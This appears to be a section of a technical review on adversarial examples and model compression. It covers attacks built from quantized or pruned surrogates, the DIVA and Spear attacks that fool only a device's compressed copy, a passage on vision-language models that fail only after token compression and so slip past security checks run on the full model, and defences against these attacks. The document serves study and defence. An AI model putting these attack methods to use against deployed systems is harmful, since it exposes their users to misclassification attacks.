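But a larger ensemble of uncompressed models did about as well. LGV, an earlier method, fine-tunes the full-precision network for ten passes and saves 40 snapshots to attack in turn. With CIM, LGV fooled ordinary networks 94.0% of the time and adversarially trained ones 82.4% of the time, compared with 93.5% and 82.6% for the quantization-aware attack. The quantized source needed a tenth of the training and a fortieth of the storage.

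### Pruning the source at random

Pruning can produce many more variants than switching one rounding step on and off. Wang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, use it for targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class. They take the 70% of weights with the smallest absolute values and delete each with probability one half. This removes about 35% of the network's weights, with no retraining.

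The attack makes a new random selection at each of its 100 steps, so each step uses only one pruned copy of each source network. Because momentum carries earlier gradients forward, the attack in effect averages over many copies. The time per attack rises only slightly for most networks.

The table gives the average targeted success rate on three other convolutional networks, with perturbations limited to 16/255. Ghost Networks is an earlier method that makes variants of a model by randomly dropping activations or rescaling skip connections. The attacks in all three columns use the same momentum and image transformations.

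| Source | No variants | Ghost Networks | Random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.9% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.7% | 39.2% | 45.5% |
| VGG-16 | 21.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 13.2% |

When the attacker only wanted any wrong answer, random pruning helped less. From ResNet-50, it raised success from 89.4% to 92.9%.

Pruning also helped when the attacker had several source networks. For examples built on three different networks and tested on a fourth, pruning raised the average targeted success rate from 75.2% to 81.3%. For examples built on four networks and tested on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, it raised the number of successes from 27 to 50 out of 100 images. However, with or without pruning, targeted examples from ordinary networks almost never fooled networks adversarially trained with a multi-step attack.

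Wang and colleagues varied the prunable share from 10% to 90% and found that average success was highest at 70%. A larger share makes the copies more varied but less accurate. VGG-16 keeps its accuracy even after losing 80% of its weights, and on this network protecting the large weights gave almost no advantage over Ghost Networks. The other three networks fail under such heavy pruning, and on them protecting the large weights gave a larger advantage.

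### Shared features or an ensemble effect?

Random pruning might help because averaging over variants cancels features specific to each variant. Alternatively, small weights might encode features specific to one network, so deleting those weights leaves the features that different networks share.

A simple calculation shows how averaging could work. Suppose each variant's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3 that differs between variants. The cosine between one variant's gradient and the shared direction is 1/√10, or 0.32. Averaging 20 variants shrinks the unrelated part to 3/√20, or 0.67, and raises the cosine to 0.83. But averaging does not cancel features that every variant of one source shares, even if no other network has them.

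The pruned copies seem varied enough for this. In a test on only ten images, Wang and colleagues found that perturbations made on different pruned copies of one network were nearly at right angles to each other, almost as close to perpendicular as perturbations made on different networks.

An experiment by a different group counts against the small-weights explanation. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters*, delete the weights that matter least to the source's answer on the current image. They score each weight by

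importance of weight θᵢ = |(∂L / ∂θᵢ) · θᵢ|

and recompute the scores at every step. With their strongest attack, masking 15% to 30% of the weights raised average untargeted success by 2.9 to 5.2 points, depending on the source. When they ranked weights by absolute value alone, the benefit disappeared.

Yang, Yu and colleagues ranked weights by absolute value, which doesn't depend on the image, so they deleted the same weights at every step. They were therefore attacking one fixed, magnitude-pruned copy, and it was no better a source than the intact network. Wang and colleagues also deleted small weights, but they made a new selection each time, and transfer improved. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because one group measured untargeted success and the other targeted success. Yang, Yu and colleagues also reused the masking proportions from their own method, and those proportions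 may not suit ranking by absolute value.

A 2025 follow-up, the *RaPA* attack by Su and colleagues, dropped the protection of large weights. It deletes a random 5% of a ResNet-50's parameters at each pass, but only in the linear and normalization layers. Over 16 target networks, its targeted success averaged 72.4%, compared with 48.0% for Wang's method, which Su and colleagues re-tested, and 42.0% for an attack that only resized images at random. The baselines did not all use the same image transformations, so these gaps are only a rough guide to the value of each pruning rule.

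Deleting parameters in the normalization layers alone gave 72.1%. Those parameters scale and shift whole channels, so setting a scale to zero removes a channel's signal regardless of how large its weights are. Randomly disrupting the source model can therefore improve transfer a lot, even if the deletion doesn't target small weights.

Su and colleagues explain the gain by the over-reliance described earlier, in which an adversarial example depends on a few of the source's weights. For a deletion probability p, they approximate the average loss over random deletions as

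average loss ≈ L + (p(1 − p) / 2) · Σᵢ (∂²L / ∂θᵢ²) · θᵢ²

The sum adds the importance scores of all the weights, so an attack that minimizes the average loss should avoid depending heavily on any one weight. The derivation treats the average change in each weight as zero, but deletion shrinks each weight by a fraction p on average, which adds the term −p · Σᵢ (∂L / ∂θᵢ) · θᵢ. This term is also proportional to p, so a small p does not justify omitting it, and the formula is only a rough guide.

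Deleting the most important 0.1% of weights lowered targeted success from 42.0% for the intact network to 27.7%, and deleting the top 1% lowered it to 0.2%. Random deletion avoids this damage if the deletion rate, p, is small. As p rose, the variants differed more but classified less accurately, and transfer peaked at p = 5%.

If random pruning works mainly by adding variety, it should help less when the attacker already has several different networks. Su and colleagues' results fit this. Against six transformers, random pruning of a single ResNet-50 beat CFM, a strong attack that mixes in features from other images, by 12.8 percentage points (45.0% to 32.2%). With five source networks, the lead fell to 2.6 points (63.3% to 60.7%).

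Varying the surrogates also improves transfer without compression. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes an attack that uses a different selection of complete networks at each step. The paper reports that transfer improves as the pool grows, though more slowly beyond about 20 networks, and that a mix of designs generally works better than a single family. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* describes making variants from a few base networks as a substitute that requires fewer resources.

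A plain ensemble effect does not explain everything, since a single 2-bit network without alternation also beat its full-precision version on average. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantization makes the source's loss flatter around the adversarial example. The target's loss surface differs a little from the source's, and in a flat region a small difference is less likely to undo the attack. They measure

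sharpness = 100 · (L(x′) − Lₘᵢₙ) / (1 + Lₘᵢₙ)

where Lₘᵢₙ is the lowest loss within a small distance of the adversarial example x′. At a distance of 0.0005, sharpness was 71.8 for the full-precision ResNet-34, 25.6 for the 2-bit version and 27.5 for the fine-tuned source.

Flatness could explain why the 2-bit network outperformed the full-precision one. It does not explain why the fine-tuned source's average success was 13.7 points higher than the plain 2-bit network's, because the fine-tuned source was no flatter. On VGG-16, sharpness fell even further, from 91.3 to 25.6, but success under MIM rose by only about five points.

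Gradient alignment explains even less. The average cosine similarity with the targets' gradients was 0.118 for the full-precision ResNet-34, 0.120 for the 2-bit version and 0.125 for the fine-tuned source.

An attacker can also flatten a surrogate's loss surface without compressing the model. *Going Further* (2023) found that seven training methods that reduce sharpness all made adversarial examples from the surrogate transfer better. Comparing a 2-bit network with an equally flat full-precision one would show whether low precision improves transfer for any reason besides flatness.

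### Does this help someone who has a device?

In these studies, researchers compressed the source models specifically for the attack. They chose the bit-width or the share of weights to delete, could change it between steps, and kept usable gradients. The targets were mostly unrelated networks, and the perturbation limit was usually 16/255, twice the common setting. An attacker who takes a model from a device gets whatever compression its maker chose, often int8, and usually wants to attack the full-precision original.

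Fixed pruning of the source model does little to improve transfer, even to unrelated networks. The magnitude ranking failed, and *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning* (2023) reports that pruning a ResNet50 source raised the average attack success rate by only 1.2 to 1.6 points. In one of the paper's two tests, success against one of the five targets fell.

The device owner could still create variants by rebuilding the model in floating point and deleting parameters at random, or by switching activation rounding on and off. The VGG-16 version of the quantization-aware attack requires switching weight rounding off, which the owner could not do because the original weights are on the server. Fine-tuning would also need suitable training data.

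It is unclear whether such variants would help against the original. Averaging helps against unrelated networks because it removes the source's peculiarities, but an int8 copy shares most of these with its original, so removing them could weaken the attack. The loss would probably be small, since *RaPA* examples made on Inception-v3 still fooled that network 97.4% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a simpler attack.

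Randomly pruned variants seem more promising for a heavily compressed and retrained copy, which has less in common with its original. When Su and colleagues deleted the 0.5% of weights that each example relied on most, 64.5% of *RaPA* examples still worked, compared with at most 51.3% for the other methods. Examples that still work after such deletions may also transfer from a 2-bit copy to its original. One could test this for both light and heavy compression by running PGD on int8 and 2-bit copies, with and without random pruning, and trying the examples on the original.

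When the full model is the target, pruning the source may be worthwhile simply because it reduces the computation needed to generate attacks. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) prune a copy of a language-model classifier and use it to generate training attacks on the full model. Naive pruning made those attacks much less effective, but removing the least important 25% of neurons in certain layers, measured by their effect on the loss, kept the attacks useful and cut the computation per training step by about 20%.

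## Can an input fool only the compressed version?

An attacker who has both versions can alter most photographs so that the compressed model gets them wrong and the original still gets them right. Hao and colleagues designed DIVA (differential evasive attack) to do this. Against int8 copies of three ImageNet networks, it succeeded on at least 92% of images. PGD run on the same copies succeeded on at most 51%.

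The original and compressed versions already disagree on some ordinary photographs. DIVA deliberately creates inputs that cause such disagreements, without changing either model's weights. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) instead studies backdoors that someone plants in the weights and that act only after quantization.

### How DIVA works

DIVA looks for the altered image that maximizes

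L = p_original(y) − c · p_copy(y)

where the two p's are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the correct label y. The first term rewards the attacker for keeping the original right, and the second for making the copy wrong. The constant c sets the balance and is normally 1. Both probabilities are usually close to 1 on a clean image, so the loss starts near 0. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the original is certain of the right answer and the copy gives it no chance.

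The search procedure is the same as in PGD except for the loss. PGD uses only the compressed copy's loss, so nothing prevents the resulting input from fooling the original too.

In the four-input linear model from earlier, the extra term slightly widens the range of steps that fool only the rounded copy. An attack on the copy alone leaves the third input unchanged and fools only the copy at steps between 0.150 and 0.165. An attack that uses both scores, with c = 2, also raises the third input. This helps keep the original correct and doesn't affect the copy, so the range becomes 0.150 to 0.171.

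Pruning widens the range of steps that fool only the copy. With two weights pruned, the copy ignores two inputs, and the attacker can use both to help keep the original correct. The range grows from 0.133–0.213 to 0.133–0.319.

With c = 1, the two terms would nearly cancel in this example. DIVA can use c = 1 because it works with probabilities, which barely change with the image when they are close to 1. The less confident model therefore has more influence on the first steps. This was usually the copy, which on average gave the correct class 7.9 points less probability than the original did.

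Attacks designed to fool one model but not another existed before DIVA. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes one from 2019 that adds up the losses of a "friend" classifier, which must classify the input correctly, and an "enemy" classifier, which must misclassify it.

### Results on quantized and pruned copies

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned public ImageNet versions of ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121 on 20,000 images to make the full-precision originals. They then made the int8 copies with two passes of quantization-aware training. Further passes did not improve accuracy but made the copies' predictions differ from the originals' more often, so retraining probably contributed to the differences that DIVA exploits.

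The attacks used 3,000 images that all the relevant models classified correctly, with 20 steps of size 1/255 and a total perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows how often the compressed copy was wrong and the original right. Each range covers the results for the three networks.

| Attack | Models the attacker has | Only the copy fooled |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the copy | Copy | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA | Both | 92.3–97% |
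| DIVA with one surrogate | Copy | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA with two surrogates | Neither | 30.3–77.2% |

DIVA tries to avoid fooling the original models, but it fooled the compressed copies almost as often as PGD did. It succeeded against the copies on 95.1% to 97.0% of images, including images that also fooled the originals, compared with 98.4% to 98.7% for PGD.

The two versions can disagree strongly on DIVA's examples, which are more than inputs that happen to fall between two almost identical decision boundaries. In one case, the int8 ResNet50 classified a pineapple as a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79% confidence, while the original classified it correctly with 76% confidence. On average, the two versions' confidence in the correct class differed by 57 to 72 percentage points with DIVA, compared with 19 to 25 with PGD. Small differences in many layers can evidently add up to a large one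 when an attacker searches for the right perturbation.

Hao and colleagues also tested networks pruned to a third of their size, and versions that were both pruned and quantized. With access to both models, DIVA fooled the copy but not the original on at least 97.8% of images in every case. PGD's success rate was much closer to DIVA's than it had been on the quantized copies. The pruned copies already disagreed with their originals on 17% to 34% of clean images, so an attack designed only to fool the copy often failed to fool the original. These results may not apply to pruned copies that agree more often with their originals.

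DIVA also worked on a real int8 model running on an ARM processor, the type found in phones. The model recognized the faces of 150 people with 99.0% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the original. TensorFlow Lite provides no gradients, so Hao and colleagues took them from the version of the network used in quantization-aware training. DIVA still succeeded on 98% of images. In a test on ten people, a variant of the attack could make the int8 model mistake each person for about eight chosen identities on average. The attacks altered digital images directly, so the results do not show whether the perturbations would still work if photographed by a security camera.

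### Rebuilding the original from the device copy

An attacker who has only the device copy needs a stand-in, or surrogate, for the original. Like Hong and colleagues, Hao and colleagues assume the attacker can rebuild the device's network with usable gradients. The attacker then trains a full-precision surrogate with the same design to reproduce the copy's answers, a method called knowledge distillation. The training used 12,811 images, none of which had been used to fine-tune the original. Next, the attacker runs DIVA on the copy and the surrogate and tries the resulting inputs on the original.

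The surrogate approximated the original well. On 71% to 96% of images, the attack fooled the compressed model but not the original, which the attacker had never seen. This is a demanding test because the surrogate has to predict how the original will respond to images altered to exploit small differences between models.

But the device copy may have supplied only part of this information. Hao and colleagues had fine-tuned the originals from public ImageNet weights, and the surrogates also started from such weights where possible. Distillation trains a surrogate to repeat the copy's answers, including its mistakes, but an attacker using DIVA needs to know which of those mistakes the original does not make. The public weights probably helped a lot in identifying them.

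An attacker would not have this advantage against a firm that trained its model privately. The attacker could instead start the surrogate from the copy's weights, which Hao and colleagues allow for but did not report separately. Testing that version, and the public network without distillation, would show how much of the original an attacker can rebuild from the device alone.

An attacker with access to neither model distils a full-precision surrogate for the original, then quantizes it to make a surrogate for the copy. In this setting, the attack's success rate fell to between 30% and 77%. It fell to between 18% and 21% under Hao and colleagues' stricter measure, which also requires the copy's answer to be absent from the original's five most likely classes. That is lower than the rate for PGD run on the real copy. An attacker who wants to fool only the copy therefore benefits a lot from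 knowing its exact weights.

### Why the transfer rate depends on the attack

The DIVA experiments also give a transfer rate from int8 image classifiers to their originals, which few other studies measured. PGD fooled the int8 ResNet50 on 98.7% of images and fooled only the int8 version on 40.8%. It therefore fooled both versions on about 58% of images, so 59% of the successful examples transferred. The averages over the three networks give the same figure.

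This is well below the 99% transfer that Yang and colleagues found from a full-precision ResNet-18 to its 8-bit version, although their perturbation limit was twice as large. It is also below the near-perfect transfer in Rehman and Shafique's EEG tests. An int8 copy can still be useful for creating attacks on the original, even though some of them won't transfer.

DIVA's examples almost never transferred between the same two ResNet50s. They fooled the compressed copy on 97.0% of images, and on 96.9% they fooled the copy but not the original.

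Both rates are correct because they describe different examples. Among the changes to an image that stay within the limit, some fool only the copy, some only the original, and many fool both. PGD searches for changes that make the copy as wrong as possible, and more than half of those it found also fooled the original. DIVA searches for changes that fool only the copy. Because a transfer rate depends on the attack's objective, it can't by itself measure how much of their vulnerability the models share.

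Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, demonstrated the same effect without compression. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, plus ten more from different random starting points. His attack minimizes

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the attacked network, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, y is the correct class, and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. He then tried the examples on a newly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the attack.

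| Limit on the change | Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel value | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| 8/255 per pixel value | Two-term loss | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Total length of 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Total length of 2.5 | Two-term loss | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attacker therefore does not need the exact model that the examples are meant not to fool. This makes DIVA's success with a surrogate more plausible, though a compressed copy is much more similar to its original than Nakkiran's separately trained networks are to each other, so the attack has fewer differences to exploit.

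Adversarial training makes it harder to find inputs that fool only the compressed version. On an adversarially trained ResNet50 and its quantized copy, DIVA with c = 5 fooled only the copy on 12.8% of images, compared with 10.5% for PGD. Lowering c to 1.5 increased DIVA's lead over PGD to about ten percentage points. Hao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shrinks the region where the two versions disagree.

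### Spear

*Spear* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a later attack that also exploits differences between versions. It trains a neural network to produce the perturbations instead of searching afresh for each image. A second network learns to tell altered images from clean ones, which pushes the first to keep its changes small. The training loss rewards agreement between the original and compressed models on clean images and disagreement on altered ones, comparing both their predicted labels and the probabilities they assign to all labels.

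As described, this loss does not specify which model should be wrong. It would also count an image that fools only the original as a disagreement, whereas DIVA's loss would penalize that image. But Yu and colleagues report that Spear barely affected the originals in tests on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and Swin Transformer. The compressed models, which included sparse, int8, int4 and 8-bit floating-point versions, did about as badly as they did under ordinary attacks, or worse.

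They also tested object detectors on COCO, a set of everyday scenes. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, an int8 RetinaNet had an average precision of 33.7 under PGD and 32.5 under Spear. An int8 Mask R-CNN scored 35.6 and 33.1. The results cover Spear's effect only on the compressed detectors, so they do not show whether it also affected the originals. The PGD baseline also looks weak, since raising its limit from 0.001 to 0.1, more than three times the common 8/255, lowered the RetinaNet's score by less than five points.

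Yu and colleagues removed the terms of the loss one at a time to see which mattered. For a ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights pruned and a limit of 0.01, accuracy under attack was 50.6% with the full loss. Removing either of the two terms for altered images raised it to about 57%, while removing either clean-image term raised it to only 52% or 53%. If both classifiers are fixed, the clean-image terms can't affect the attacking network, so those smaller differences may be due to variation between training runs.

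### Why testing the server model can miss these inputs

An engineer investigating a user's report that a phone mislabelled a picture may run the picture on the server model, get the right label and close the report. Hao and colleagues argue that this is likely because a firm may maintain thousands of compressed versions for different devices and typically uses only the original for validation and debugging. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) likewise found that various methods for testing neural networks examine the model before quantization.

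Testing the compressed model with adversarial examples made on the original is not enough either. Yu and colleagues criticize this common practice because it can miss inputs that affect only the compressed model. The tester needs to attack the compressed model itself, run each resulting image through both versions and compare the outputs. Some defences also use this comparison to detect attacks.

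Similar accuracy on clean images does not show that a compressed model and its original will agree on altered ones. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, studied an 8-bit ResNet-20 that disagreed with its original on only 62 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their search tool, DFLARE, adds noise or blur to an image, keeps the changes that push the two models' outputs further apart, and repeats until the labels differ. It needs only the models' output probabilities. Across 21 pairs of models, DFLARE found a disagreement for every starting image, after about 25 queries on average.

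DFLARE's success rate is not comparable with DIVA's because DFLARE counts any disagreement between the two models, even if the original is wrong, and does not keep changes to the input within a small fixed limit. But it can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. Tian and colleagues made 13 copies of a VGG-16, each with a different layer pruned. All the copies had accuracies between 86.2% and 86.4%, yet disagreements were much easier to find after pruning the first layer than the last.

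Ordinary attacks rarely found inputs that fool only the compressed model. In a preliminary test on three compressed MNIST models, an average of only 18.6 out of 10,000 FGSM and Carlini-Wagner examples were classified differently by the compressed model and its original. According to *DiverGet* (2022), in 2018 TensorFuzz became the first tool to search for such inputs systematically, but the early tools were tested mainly on simple models with only their weights quantized.

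The same gap in testing can arise when a system compresses the image instead of the weights. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often drop or merge image tokens to save computation. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) warns that security checks usually run without this compression. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that lowers the priority of important tokens while preserving their content. On one such model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an average of 20.4% of eligible inputs failed only after compression, while 6.9% failed with all tokens present.

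Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, obtained a similar result with a perturbation limit of just 2/255. The uncompressed model kept 96.3% of its clean accuracy. The compressed model failed on 22.1% of the images that it had answered correctly before the attack and that the uncompressed model still answered correctly. Testing only the uncompressed model would have missed these failures.

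## Can a developer compress a model so that attacks transfer less?

A developer can compress a model so that attacks built on the original transfer less to the compressed copy, for example by choosing which weights to prune. However, most defences tested so far leave the copy easy to attack directly, and few experiments check whether someone who has the copy can use it to fool the original. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, has the best evidence. It makes both versions harder to fool, rather than giving them different weaknesses.

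### Pruning the weights that attacks rely on

Ordinary pruning removes the weights that matter least. O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, instead remove the weights that contribute most to mistakes on adversarial examples. They run PGD on the original and score each weight by

score of weight θᵢ = −Σ ∂L(θ, x′, y) / ∂θᵢ

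where x′ is an adversarial example made from a training image and the sum covers the training set. They delete the weights with the lowest scores, which are those where an increase would raise the loss on adversarial examples the most.

This criterion ignores the weight's sign. Deleting a weight changes the loss by about −θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ. If the gradient is 2, deleting a weight of 0.5 lowers the loss by about 1, but deleting a weight of −0.5 raises it by about 1. Both weights get the same score, so the method probably deletes some weights that were lowering the loss.

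They tested the method on four CIFAR-10 networks, keeping between 1/2 and 1/32 of the weights and then fine-tuning for 40 passes through the data. Ranking the weights within each layer usually produced networks that could not learn the task. Ranking them across the whole network lowered clean accuracy only slightly more than ordinary pruning did. PGD examples made on the original, with a limit of 8/255, never reduced these copies' accuracy far below their clean accuracy. Such examples transferred reasonably well to copies made with light ordinary pruning.

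The test probably makes the method look better than it is. The adversarial examples were made from training images, which were also used for the pruning scores and the fine-tuning, while clean accuracy was measured on test images. Networks usually do better on images they were trained on, so the comparison understates how much the attacks reduce accuracy. Adversarial examples made from new images would give a fairer result.

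Random pruning also reduced transfer when it removed relatively few weights, so the criterion for choosing weights may matter less than how much the pruning disrupts the network. Random and greedy pruning both delete many large weights that magnitude pruning would keep, so fine-tuning has to rebuild more of the network. An experiment could separate the two explanations by deleting random weights of the same sizes as those the greedy method selects.

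Gradient masking can't explain the lower transfer, because the attacker computed the gradients on the unpruned original. PGD also worked well when run directly on the pruned copies. The method therefore helps only against an attacker who has the original but not the device. Such an attacker might prune the original in the same way and attack the result, but O'Brien Weiss and colleagues did not try this. They also did not test whether examples made on the pruned copy fool the original.

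### Keeping perturbations small inside the network

Lin and colleagues designed defensive quantization to stop perturbations from growing through the layers, so that rounding is more likely to erase them than enlarge them. They train the network to minimize

L = cross-entropy + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for a square matrix is zero when all its singular values are 1, so that the layer preserves the length of every input. A layer with singular values of 1.5 and 0.5 would add (1.5² − 1)² + (0.5² − 1)², or about 2.1, to the sum.

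With β = 0.001, a Wide ResNet with 1-bit activations kept 51.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a direct FGSM attack at 8/255. With ordinary 1-bit quantization, accuracy under attack was 9.0%, but that network's clean accuracy was only 42.0%. Most of the improvement over an ordinary full-precision network came from the penalty, which raised accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 49.1% without quantization. Quantization added at most 2.7 points more.

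FGSM makes the defence look much stronger than it is. The table shows accuracy under PGD at the same limit. Defensive quantization here uses a stronger penalty and 1-bit activations. The transferred examples came from a separately trained VGG-16, and the adversarial training used FGSM with a random first step.

| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10: direct PGD | CIFAR-10: transferred PGD | SVHN: direct PGD | SVHN: transferred PGD |
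|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1% | 64% | 5% | 58% |
| Defensive quantization | 4% | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Adversarial training | 43% | 91% | 30% | 83% |
| Both | 50% | 92% | 47% | 89% |

On CIFAR-10, defensive quantization alone lowered accuracy under transferred PGD attacks from 64% to 50%, although Lin and colleagues, who proposed the method, write that it consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks. It helped more reliably when combined with adversarial training.

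Direct attacks always did more damage than transferred ones, so there is no clear sign of gradient masking. The attacker also knew about the rounding and used the straight-through estimator to approximate gradients through it. But PGD took only ten steps of one brightness level each, so a longer attack might do better against the combined defence.

None of these examples came from the network's own full-precision original or from a compressed copy of it. The penalty might increase transfer between an original and its compressed copy. It limits how much each layer amplifies a perturbation, so it also limits how much each layer amplifies the rounding errors that separate the copy from the original. The two models' scores should therefore stay closer together.

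### Combining several precisions

Bernhard and colleagues tried to use poor transfer between bit-widths as a defence. Their system runs the full-precision network alongside four versions with 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit weights and activations. For CIFAR-10, it returns a prediction only if at least four of the five networks agree, and for SVHN, only if all five do.

When Carlini-Wagner examples were made on the full-precision network, the system either declined to answer or answered correctly on 60% of them for CIFAR-10 and 84% for SVHN. Most of these were refusals. On CIFAR-10, it classified only about 14% of all the examples correctly and 40% wrongly, and declined the rest. On SVHN, it answered just 15%, nearly all of them wrongly. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working would count a refusal as a success.

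The system also declined to classify 13% of the clean images in each dataset. It was 90% accurate on the CIFAR-10 images it classified, so it got about 78% of all clean CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 89% for the full-precision network alone.

The 1-bit network alone did better than the ensemble on CIFAR-10, correctly classifying 64% of the same Carlini-Wagner examples. Two other attacks gave a similar result:

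| Attack on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network | 1-bit network: correct | Ensemble: correct or declined |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 64% | 60% |
| BIM | 64% | 44% |
| SPSA | 64% | 41% |

The voting rule probably explains this. Four matching answers were enough on CIFAR-10, so an example that fooled the other four networks in the same way could succeed even if the 1-bit network gave a different answer. On SVHN, where all five answers had to match, the ensemble did better than the 1-bit network. However, the 1-bit network is less accurate on clean images.

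Bernhard and colleagues say the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model. Such an attacker could build one example against all five networks at once. The ensemble also defeats the purpose of compression, because its five networks together need about 42 bits per weight (32 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4), almost a third more than the original alone.

Ravikumar and colleagues' method, TREND, averages the transfer rate in both directions for each pair of networks, picks networks with low rates for an ensemble, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. One of the ensembles for CIFAR-10 combined three ResNet18s, which took ordinary, 2-bit and 1-bit images as input, respectively. All three kept full-precision weights, since quantizing weights or activations had no consistent effect on transfer.

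They tested it against an attacker who has every member's gradients. The usual attack averages these gradients, but one member with large gradients can then dominate. Their own attack averages only the signs:

direction = sign( average of sign(Gᵢ) )

where Gᵢ is the gradient of member i. If the gradients for one pixel value are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.2, the ordinary average is positive, but two of the three members vote for a negative change. Using the signs made attacks up to 1.56 times as successful, so tests that use the ordinary average can overstate an ensemble's robustness.

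The ensemble was 8.43 times as robust as the full-precision network when perturbations were limited to 0.01, about a third of the common 8/255. It was only 1.30 times as robust as the network with 1-bit images, so rounding the images alone gave most of the gain.

Some of that gain may be masking. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a change of 0.01 can push only about 2% of them across the single threshold of a 1-bit image, and the attack's substitute gradient does not identify which ones. An attack that targeted pixels near the threshold, or one that used only the networks' outputs, would be a better test.

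### Training the original to resist attacks

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto retrained full-precision networks with four defences and then rounded them to int8. They generated the attacks using the retrained full-precision networks, so the attacker had access to the defended model before rounding.

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of the first. PGD adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples made on the network itself, and ensemble adversarial training adds examples made on other networks. Sinkhorn adversarial training also brings the network's representations of clean and altered images closer together. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the first three methods. The average change DeepFool makes to the images estimates how far they lie from the retrained original's decision boundary.

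| Training of the original | int8 clean accuracy | DeepFool's average change | int8 under transferred AutoAttack | int8 under transferred Carlini-Wagner L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 0.08 | 9.8% | 5.6% |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 0.09 | 65.7% | 5.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8% | 0.42 | 73.2% | 18.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6% | 0.08 | 8.2% | 4.0% |

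Costa and Pinto conclude that none of the four defences mitigates transfer to int8. They base this on the gap in accuracy between the original and the int8 copy on the same examples. For the two attacks that had transferred best, the largest gap rose from 5.6 to 17.2 points, which they consider too small to count as mitigation.

That measure shows whether the two versions share weaknesses, but a firm also cares about how often attacks succeed. PGD adversarial training raised the int8 copy's accuracy under transferred AutoAttack by more than 60 percentage points. But AutoAttack's changes were limited to a size of only 0.004, and Carlini-Wagner L∞ still fooled most copies by making changes about 2.5 times as large as before the training.

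Distillation's apparent success against AutoAttack is probably due to gradient masking. Distillation barely moved the decision boundary, and Carlini-Wagner L∞ succeeded with changes no larger than those it needed on the ordinary network. AutoAttack's average change also fell from 0.17 to 0.04, which suggests that it left many images unaltered. Its examples failed on the int8 copy mainly because they had already failed on the full-precision original.

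PGD adversarial training moved the decision boundary much farther from the images, so at least part of its protection is real. Sinkhorn training also moved it farther away on all three datasets. Ensemble adversarial training gave the int8 copy no protection from either attack on CIFAR-10, even though its designers intended it to counter transferred examples.

### Adversarial fine-tuning after compression

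Adversarial training takes a long time, so a developer may not want to repeat it for every compressed version. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, compressed networks first and then trained them on adversarial examples, typically for three passes over the data. On CIFAR-10 this took about 10 minutes, compared with 118 minutes for full adversarial training.

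The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 after int8 quantization or filter pruning at 80% sparsity. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under direct attack.

| Compressed network | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary original, int8 | 88.2% / 0.1% | 90.8% / 0.0% | 84.2% / 60.0% |
| Ordinary original, pruned | 86.7% / 0.0% | 89.7% / 0.0% | 82.0% / 57.0% |
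| Adversarially trained original, int8 | 85.6% / 58.1% | 90.8% / 4.0% | 84.3% / 57.2% |
| Adversarially trained original, pruned | 75.0% / 35.3% | 89.3% / 3.3% | 83.2% / 57.1% |

Rounding an adversarially trained model to int8 preserved its robustness, but ordinary fine-tuning afterwards removed almost all of it. A developer who fine-tunes such a compressed model on clean images may therefore ship a model with little robustness. This is a particular risk with pruning, because developers usually fine-tune pruned models to recover lost accuracy.

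Results on larger networks were much weaker. After adversarial fine-tuning, an int8 Wide ResNet kept only 20.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The fully adversarially trained original did no better, at 20.0%.

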